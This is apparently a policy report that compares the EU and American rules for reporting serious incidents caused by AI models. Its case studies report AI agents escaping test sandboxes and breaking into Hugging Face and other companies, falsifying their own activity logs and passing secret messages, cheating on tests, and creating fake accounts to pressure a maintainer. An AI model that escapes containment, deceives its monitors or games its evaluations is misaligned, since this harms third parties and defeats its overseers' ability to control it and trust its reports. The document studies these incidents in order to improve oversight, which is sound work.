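Measure 9.1 requires developers to search for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report an incident to the developer or to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists further methods that developers should consider, including rewards for people who find faults and logging that protects users' privacy.

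This measure partly solves the problem of the pharmacy's complaints, because the pharmacy would know whom to contact, but it does not require the pharmacy to pass anything on.

**Recording what happened.** Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
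6. what the developer has done or plans to do about it;
7. what the developer recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any failure of its safeguards;
9. related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first report must cover the first seven items. If a developer lacks some of this information, it must record that the information is missing, so it can't use an unfinished investigation as a reason to report late. Near misses appear only in the ninth item, as background to an incident that did cause harm. The code does not require a report for a near miss alone, although a developer may have to reassess its safety framework after one.

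The first report covers much more than the reports the American states require. The recommendation to the authorities could be especially useful in an emergency. For example, the pharmacy model's developer might know that six other companies had received the same update, and advise the AI Office to warn them.

**Reporting on time.** Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of harm, "save in exceptional circumstances":

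- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health (mental or physical), property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the pharmacy example, a hospital doctor calls the developer on day six about a patient who took the wrong dose. If the call makes the model's involvement clear, the first report is due by day 21. A patient dies on day nine. If the developer learns of the death and its connection with the chatbot that day, it must report the death by day 19. The engineers do not trace the error to the update until day 20, but the first report does not need to include the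 root cause.

The two-day deadline may be hard to apply, because a developer often cannot know that soon whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible. The code lets the developer act on a reasonable suspicion about the cause, but has no similar provision for how long the disruption will last. If a cyberattack caused the disruption, the five-day deadline would probably apply anyway.

A developer must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved when the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce any related systemic risk. The developer makes this judgement first, so it could close a case too early. It can also combine similar incidents, such as the cases of the 30 patients who followed the chatbot's advice, in one report if it meets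 the deadline for the first incident.

**Keeping records.** Under Measure 9.4, developers must keep the documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later. The code's preamble also calls for developers to have processes for keeping relevant information before an incident occurs, because that information may already be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of the incident.

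#### Stolen weights under the code

The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting security breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). As worded, it requires a report when an intruder copies a model's weights, even if nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone. None of the three American states requires a report in that case.

A developer could object that the deadline applies only to a "serious incident", and that the code's glossary gives the Act's definition priority. Under that definition, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to one of the four harms. On this reading, the breach would shorten the deadline for reporting a harm but would not by itself create a duty to report. The developer could also argue that a stolen file is not a malfunction of an AI system.

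The AI Office could reply that weights worth billions of euros are property, and that stealing them is serious harm to property. It could also point out that the code expressly covers cases where a model copies its own weights, which would make little sense if developers had to wait for a death or a blackout before reporting. The code's instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks also favours the broader reading. A developer that has signed the code would be unwise to let the five days pass without reporting.

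### The Commission's template

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55, with fields that match the information required by Commitment 9. The form therefore gives developers a common format but does not settle which incidents are serious or how indirectly a model can cause one and still trigger the duty to report.

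act legal noticed that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This is a small omission but an odd one, since the code requires developers to file all three kinds for any incident that takes more than a few weeks to resolve.

### Developers that have not signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on incidents. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Some signatories have no model with systemic risk, so Commitment 9 does not currently apply to them.

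A developer of a model with systemic risk must obey Article 55 even if it has not signed the code of practice. It has to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but no text specifies how many days that allows. It must also show the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate. The AI Office would probably use the code's deadlines as a guide, and a developer that took 40 days to report a death would have trouble justifying the delay when the code allows signatories only 10.

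The code is not legally binding, even on those who sign it. If a signatory misses the five-day deadline, the Commission would have to show that the delay also broke Article 55. Signatories do gain some certainty, because the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have accepted the code as an adequate way to comply.

### What the Commission can enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer for failing to report. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, require access to a model, order its recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

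The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first test of the office's new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews as reporting that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

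The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its data and question its staff. These powers concern AI systems whose provider also developed the model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and not the duty in Article 55. They could still help the office discover an unreported incident.

The reports themselves are confidential under Article 78 of the Act, so the public may not learn what a developer has told the office.

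### The EU and American duties compared

The code is in a separate column because it sets the details only for developers that have signed it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Those of them that have signed | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
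| **Trigger** | An incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm | The same and, on its plain wording, a cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights | Interference with weights, loss of control, a catastrophic risk that materialises, or a model deceiving its developer |
| **Severity threshold** | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; any breach of fundamental rights obligations | The same; a cybersecurity breach must be "serious" | One death or injury for weights and loss of control; over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for catastrophic risk; for deception, no harm but a materially increased catastrophic risk |
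| **What starts the clock** | Not specified | Awareness that the model was involved, with its causal role established or reasonably suspected | Discovery in California; reasonable belief in New York and Illinois |
| **Deadline and content** | "Without undue delay"; relevant information and possible corrective measures | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for seven items; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; a short statement, with optional updates |
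| **Who receives the report** | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, in confidence | The same | A designated state office; in Illinois, also the Attorney General |

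## Should a duty to report wait until someone is harmed?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. Nobody died or was injured. Because the American and European laws mostly apply only after harm, lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI had to tell any government.

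### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The models found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials.

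The facts came out over six weeks:

- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It had told law enforcement, but it could not say whose model was responsible.
- On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. A day earlier it had disclosed a separate case, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.
- On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) describes a 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time.
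- In late August, METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations to which OpenAI had given access, published their own investigation.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that agents left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

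Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, whereas HSF Kramer understood that OpenAI became aware only after Hugging Face's announcement. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Noticing irregular activity is very different from knowing that a model has attacked another company. But if the duty to report starts when the developer knows, the choice between these dates could move the deadline by about two months.

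### The American definition, element by element

Shortly after OpenAI's announcement, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories did not apply because they require an injury, a death or catastrophic losses. Only the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer, could apply.

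The models may have used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena also saw a more innocent reading, that the models used every available means to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the companies knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. Evidence of falsified logs emerged a month later. It makes this element much easier to satisfy, because a false log misleads whoever relies on it for monitoring.

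The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the company had not planned for an attack on a real company.

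They thought the remaining element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its actions more consequential, and this intrusion caused limited financial loss and no injuries. A lawyer could answer that the models had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statutes list as means of causing a catastrophe. But the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It is hard to infer from one contained intrusion how much more likely harm on that scale has become.

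California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack to them. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law is not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. METR published its evidence on the logs about two weeks after the hearing, so Snow could not have taken it into account.

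Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the threshold is so high, the state can't easily tell a developer that has had no reportable incident from one that had an incident and didn't report it.

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the definition is circular. To decide whether the models deceived OpenAI or showed an increased risk, someone has to know a great deal about the event, and reports exist to supply that knowledge. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than a date and a short description. It need not have covered the questions they thought most useful:

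- How hard was the test environment to escape?
- Did the instructions push the models towards this behaviour?
- How long did OpenAI take to notice, and then to warn those affected?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- Was any of the harm still going on?

### Whether the EU required a report

OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the intrusion. Herbosch and his co-author, Hannes Bastians, argue that it was reportable under the AI Act but that similar events in future may not be. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether even this intrusion had to be reported, because it arguably caused none of the four harms the Act lists. Nobody was hurt, no critical infrastructure stopped working, and they see neither a breach of fundamental rights nor serious harm to property. They add that the European Commission has described cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding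 guidance.

In July, HSF Kramer's lawyers thought the answer would depend on consequences the companies were still investigating. Hugging Face did not yet know whether the intruder had reached its customers' or partners' data. If the intruder had, a regulator might have argued that the incident led to a breach of EU data protection law. That law protects a fundamental right, and the Act sets no minimum severity for such breaches.

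It is also unclear whether the Act covered the models at all, because it exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI said the models involved in the Hugging Face case were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" prototype that it never meant to sell. If Sol was already on the market, the Act applied to at least one of the two models. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the incident, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion.

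OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which appears to give developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 16 July, the deadline was 21 July, the day it told the public. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for reporting late, because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

OpenAI has also reported an event that may have fallen below the threshold. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki. Hennis finds it hard to place that event under any of the four harms, and suggests that OpenAI would have looked bad relying on a narrow reading of the Act just after saying publicly that it should disclose more.

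A report also gives a regulator something to follow up. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Formal proceedings could begin as early as December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

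### Similar disclosures, and tests that outsiders ran

When KQED published its account in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. KQED warned that other developers might have incidents they had not disclosed, and more cases emerged in the following weeks. Anthropic reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mission Local also lists Meta among the companies whose systems broke into other organisations' working systems, and notes that SB 53 did not cover these cases either.

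In September, Google acknowledged that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google said the model had treated the credentials it used as within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta add that an outside laboratory was running the test, and that Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

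OpenAI was also slow to report when one of its agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month and then emailed a general inbox for public enquiries. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

A different problem arises when the developer is not the one running the model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

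The American definition would almost certainly not cover this event, since the model deceived a stranger and not its developer, and nobody was harmed. If the code had injured someone, Anthropic would have relied largely on the institute to learn of it, yet the American laws and the EU's Article 55 place their duties on the developer. The same problem arises with the outside laboratory that tested Gemini. A law that covers dangerous events during testing therefore needs to specify whether the tester must inform the regulator, or at least the developer.

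### The case for reporting before harm

Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm is confirmed when time is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results. Stolen model weights meet all three conditions. Copies can spread within hours, and nobody can reliably recall them. If the duty began only when the developer learned of an injury, it would depend on the party least able to observe one.

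The Hugging Face intrusion only partly meets these conditions. There was little time to act, because the models spread through several internal systems over a single weekend. Knowledge of the incident was also split almost entirely between two companies. OpenAI held the records of its test, Hugging Face saw the attack, and their announcements came five days apart. But the known harm was limited and mostly reversible, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and could replace the stolen credentials. On these conditions alone, the case for a compulsory early report is weaker than it is for stolen weights, although no one could have been sure of the outcome while the attack was under way.

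A duty to report early might not have helped Hugging Face much. If OpenAI really did not connect the attack with its own test until Hugging Face spoke up, a duty to report escapes would have led to a report only after the damage was done. The duty could have helped if the irregular activity in May had led OpenAI to recognise that its models could leave their test environment. A duty to report near misses works only if the developer's monitoring detects them.

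Arnold and Llerena also argue that reporting is useful even when it does not prevent the particular harm. Governments know far less than developers about what the newest models do, and people disagree about how dangerous the models are. Real events can settle some of these disputes. But if the law requires reports only after mass casualties or huge losses, the government will learn little from them that it would not have heard from the news. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap in knowledge between governments and developers to widen, because developers are often the first users of their own most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

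Existing data breach rules mostly bind the victim, so they are no substitute for a reporting duty on AI developers. In Europe, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell a regulator, whether the intruder was a person or a machine. HSF Kramer points out that the AI Act is unusual in also placing a duty on the provider of the model. Without that second duty, an authority would hear about the damage from the victim but might not hear from the provider, which can stop the source of the damage.

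### Diseases that countries must always report

Gomez and colleagues borrow the idea of an unconditional trigger from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005. Under these rules, countries must notify the organisation of events that could become international health emergencies. For most outbreaks, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
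- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify.

For four diseases, the country must report every case without first going through the questions: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. This applies even if only one person is ill and that person recovers. Officials do not need to predict how many others will fall ill, because earlier outbreaks have shown how dangerous these diseases can be.

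The list works because a laboratory can usually establish whether a patient has smallpox. A useful AI list would need events that engineers can identify with similar confidence. Gomez and colleagues propose three entries: assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft or escape of model weights, and loss of control by the developer.

The theft of model weights fits well on a list of incidents that must always be reported. Establishing whether a theft occurred may take time, but it does not require forecasting a catastrophe. Weapons assistance is harder to define, because a model that explains the history of nerve agents and one that corrects a mistake in their production have both given information about weapons. A regulator would have to state how specific or advanced the help must be. Loss of control is the least precise of the three, and listing it would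 do little to resolve the disagreement about what it means.

Requiring reports of an event whether or not it causes harm is more useful when the event is rare. A confirmed case of smallpox is an emergency because the disease no longer circulates. If models left their test environments every week in trivial ways, reports of every escape would be less informative. Nobody has published a count of how often such escapes happen.

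### Testing eight criteria on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues investigated whether such criteria identify the right events. They collected 27 candidate criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules of other fields, including public health and finance. They kept eight and arranged them as a flowchart.

The first steps in the flowchart are to establish whether AI was a cause and whether the event falls in an excluded area, such as military use. The next step is to check the list of three events that need no confirmed harm. If none applies, the remaining questions are whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, what harm has occurred and how severe it is, whether it could spread across borders, and whether the damage is irreversible. The final criterion covers near misses that reveal a fault other systems may share. Each assessment has one of three results: "escalate"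 calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for no international response.

The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents, much as a team rehearses its emergency response on paper in a tabletop exercise. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have flagged it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

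| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **Escalate** | A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool; sexualised deepfakes made without consent; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the seeding of AI training data with propaganda |
| **Alert** | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
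| **Discard** | An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign, which triggered immediate escalation. They worked less well on harm that builds gradually across many users.

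The Moltbook case supports a separate trigger for near misses. Security researchers needed less than three minutes to get into the database, where they obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm scored only 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but criminals who found the database first could have caused harm of 4 or 5. The near-miss criterion produced an alert in this case, which a rule based on actual harm would not have done.

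The ricin case suggests that a pre-harm trigger can fail even when the rules include one. Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The flowchart requires confirmation of AI's role before it reaches the list that includes help with biological and chemical weapons, so the case never got to that list. A legislature that adopted such a list but still required proof of the model's role could lose the early warning the list is meant to provide. Requiring only a reasonable suspicion, as the EU code does, would reduce this problem.

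The agent's attack on the maintainer led to an alert rather than an escalation, although "loss of developer control" is on the immediate list. Investigators had not identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, which makes it difficult to establish whose control had failed or who would have owed a report.

The study's evidence is suggestive at best. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. They also tested criteria they had designed themselves, and there is no independent standard for which incidents deserved escalation. Their framework is for international coordination, so an incident it excludes could still deserve a report to a national regulator.

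The choice of incidents is an even more serious limit for the argument about early reporting. The researchers picked cases that were already notable, which can show whether the criteria miss important events, but not how many trivial events in a developer's ordinary records would meet them. A regulator considering a near-miss duty needs to know both.

### Vague terms, too many reports and a motive not to look

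Near misses are harder to define than deaths. A duty to report any event that "could have" caused serious harm would leave developers unsure what to report, because almost any malfunction conceivably could have. Arnold and Llerena accept that conditions such as deception and loss of control are difficult to prove. They would let either one trigger the duty, but would not require either for a report. As an alternative, they propose requiring developers to report information likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security.

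These categories don't depend on what a model intended, but "unexpected" is hardly more precise than "deceptive". Arnold and Llerena propose rulemaking, in which an agency fills in the details of a statute and revises them as it learns. The agency could add a new kind of event within months, or remove one that developers and officials have come to understand well. The duty would become clearer over time, but developers would face changing rules in its first years. A statute could reduce this uncertainty by naming a few concrete events, such as the theft of weights or a model's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, and leaving the rest to the agency.

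The number of reports could also become unmanageable. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model that was supposed to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If each attempt required a separate report within 72 hours, engineers would spend their time on forms and officials would struggle to find the few reports that mattered.

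This is a good argument against a single deadline for everything, but it does not justify ignoring near misses. Arnold and Llerena would require rapid reports only for a small set of severe events and collect periodic reports on the rest, which could be combined and anonymised. California already requires large developers to send it regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York and Illinois laws will impose the same requirement from 2027. A legislature could add near misses to those summaries without creating a new procedure. The cheating models might then be reported as a count with a few examples, while the Hugging Face intrusion would need its own notice.

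The EU code already contains part of this arrangement. Hennis notes that it calls for developers to consider near misses as well as serious incidents when they identify risks, update their reports on a model or reconsider their safety framework. Developers that have signed the code should therefore already be keeping some record of near misses. Sending the AI Office a periodic summary would take them much less work than starting from scratch.

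Early reports can also distract the people trying to stop an attack. A short first notice would limit the distraction, with the fuller account due once the event is over or when officials ask for it. European cybersecurity law already requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. OpenAI's apology to Australia also supports early notice, since the company concluded that it should have sent what it knew before finishing its investigation.

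The most difficult objection is that a developer that must report every escape it discovers has a reason to monitor less closely, or to run fewer of the tests in which models might escape. Arnold and Llerena recognise a version of this problem. If the duty applies only to what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by doing them badly or not at all.

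They would therefore combine reporting with minimum requirements for the underlying work. GovAI also proposes that the law specify which data developers must preserve, so that an investigator could later reconstruct an event the company had overlooked. It further proposes that regulators try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. Neither measure removes the motive completely. A developer can keep full records without reviewing them, and customers and journalists may still think less of a company that reports under a safe harbour.

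But harm-based duties create a similar motive. A developer whose weights have been stolen has nothing to report to the American states until it learns that someone has been injured, so it has no legal reason to search for victims. Arnold and Llerena add that under the present voluntary arrangements, companies that disclose their failures attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. A compulsory duty would at least put the silent companies under the same obligation.

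### Proposed changes

The proposals agree that some events should be reported to an authority before anyone is hurt. They differ on which events, and on what should happen after a report.

| | Gomez and colleagues | Arnold and Llerena | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Events to report without confirmed harm** | Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft or escape of weights, loss of developer control; near misses at a lower level of urgency | Model theft and loss of control; unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in high-risk fields, failures of safety or security | Near misses |
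| **Events during internal tests** | Mainly concerned with models in production use | Included, with more attention to unreleased models | Included, along with training and internal use |
| **What follows a report** | International coordination or an exchange of information | Agencies can demand details and share them with others able to act | Independent investigation of sufficiently serious events, a plan to fix the fault, and lessons for other developers |
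| **How to keep reports manageable or candid** | Separate levels for escalation and alerts | Short first notices and periodic, combined reports | Trial safe harbours for early reports |

The row on internal tests matters most for an event like the Hugging Face intrusion. Gomez and colleagues recognise that internal evaluations can reveal dangers, but they discuss escalation in the context of production use. A law that closely followed their approach might not cover a test that went wrong, unless it treated the test as over once a real company was attacked. GovAI would explicitly cover such tests. It would also require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped Hugging Face during the days when it did not know whose model had attacked it.

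GovAI called for independent investigations in response to the limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research. The two organisations could explain much of what the models did, but they had agreed not to judge the company's response. Neither the American laws nor the EU's rules require an independent investigation, so an authority could receive a prompt report and still have to rely on the developer's explanation of what went wrong.

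OpenAI's leaders opposed California's SB 1047, a broader safety bill than SB 53 that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Since the intrusion, they have publicly called for the state to strengthen SB 53, Mission Local reports. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and what the state would have learned from a report under SB 1047 depends on how officials would have applied it.

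Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. But the yearly review the law requires does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. California's legislators would have to amend that definition to make the theft of model weights or an escape from a test reportable without an injury.

The EU might need a smaller change, because its definition already includes much less extreme harms and its code of practice already mentions cybersecurity breaches and near misses. Legislators could state that the exemption for research and testing ends when a model affects systems outside the test, which would settle whether the law covers an escaped prototype. They could also add serious breaches to the harms listed in the Act. This would bind developers that have not signed the code, who can currently argue that a break-in with no lasting damage is not a serious incident.

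## How should rules treat small harms spread over millions of users?

Under the American and European laws, a developer mostly judges one event at a time. If no single event is serious enough, the developer has nothing to report, however many there are. This matters for general-purpose models because one model can hold hundreds of millions of conversations a week. A fault that slightly harms one user in 10,000 may do more total damage than an accident that makes the news. Small harms that add up to a large one are called cumulative harm.

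The American definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths and losses in "a single incident", and Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU AI Act refers to harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain" but does not set out how to detect a pattern.

Cumulative harm is also hard to describe as an event. If a user becomes delusional after months of talking to a chatbot, nobody can tell from the conversations alone whether it would have happened anyway. The harm may also have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm to children taken into foster care can be said to have ended. Some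 harms, such as a recommendation algorithm's effect on how far misinformation spreads, may not be visible in any one person.

Another problem is that a severity scale may not combine scores from different categories of harm, as was the case with the one Gomez and colleagues used. When they tested their criteria, psychological harm to chatbot users and sexualised deepfakes each scored three out of five in several categories and no higher in any. The study still lists both cases as escalated on severity, which is hard to reconcile with the scale as written.

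### What researchers have counted

The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), is that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was at least 560,000 people.

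OpenAI's 0.07% figure does not show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some of these users would have had the same symptoms without it and the company gave no comparison with people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI separately counted users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, each at 0.15% of weekly users. Some users appear in more than one group. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly include suicidal ideation in the 0.07%.

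In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They examined both Claude's behaviour and the state of its users, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

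Anthropic found severe potential to distort users' beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rates were 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. These rates measure potential harm, but the researchers also found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably underestimates, because people who later regret following the advice may never return to say so.

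The 0.07% and 0.076% figures are not comparable, because OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms over a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the model behaved in a risky way.

The Anthropic study also suggests that a regulator could not rely on complaints. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, and most users who had acted on a false belief still held it.

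The third case began on 29 December 2025, when users of the social network X became able to ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress the people in them. The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help examine 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. It classed 12,995 as sexualised images of men, women or children, which implies a total of just over three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

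The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, 29 of which were still public on 15 January (Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the total at 23,000 or more. The sample implies that figure, but "or more" is too confident, because with only 101 images to extrapolate from, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

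Estimates of how quickly the images were generated also differ. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but three million images in 11 days averages more than 11,000 an hour. The researchers probably used different definitions or studied different periods. xAI could have resolved the discrepancy from its own records.

The Grok images were on a public website, so people could learn about them without an incident report. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. In October, Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, was still issuing updates on its investigation. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce those it has, such as the Digital Services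 Act, which already requires large platforms to deal with systemic risks. The argument for relying on existing rules is weaker for private conversations, because outsiders cannot see them.

None of the American reporting laws would have covered Grok's images. In the EU, a single image might qualify as a serious incident, because it could breach obligations to protect fundamental rights. But three million separate reports would be useless, so the law needs some way to treat the images as one event.

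### Grouping events by root cause

The EU already has such a rule for banks and other financial firms. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, known as DORA, requires them to report major computer failures, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect critical services. It must also either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses, or meet at least two of these thresholds:

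| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any client or counterpart of particular importance |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely loss of important clients, or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements |
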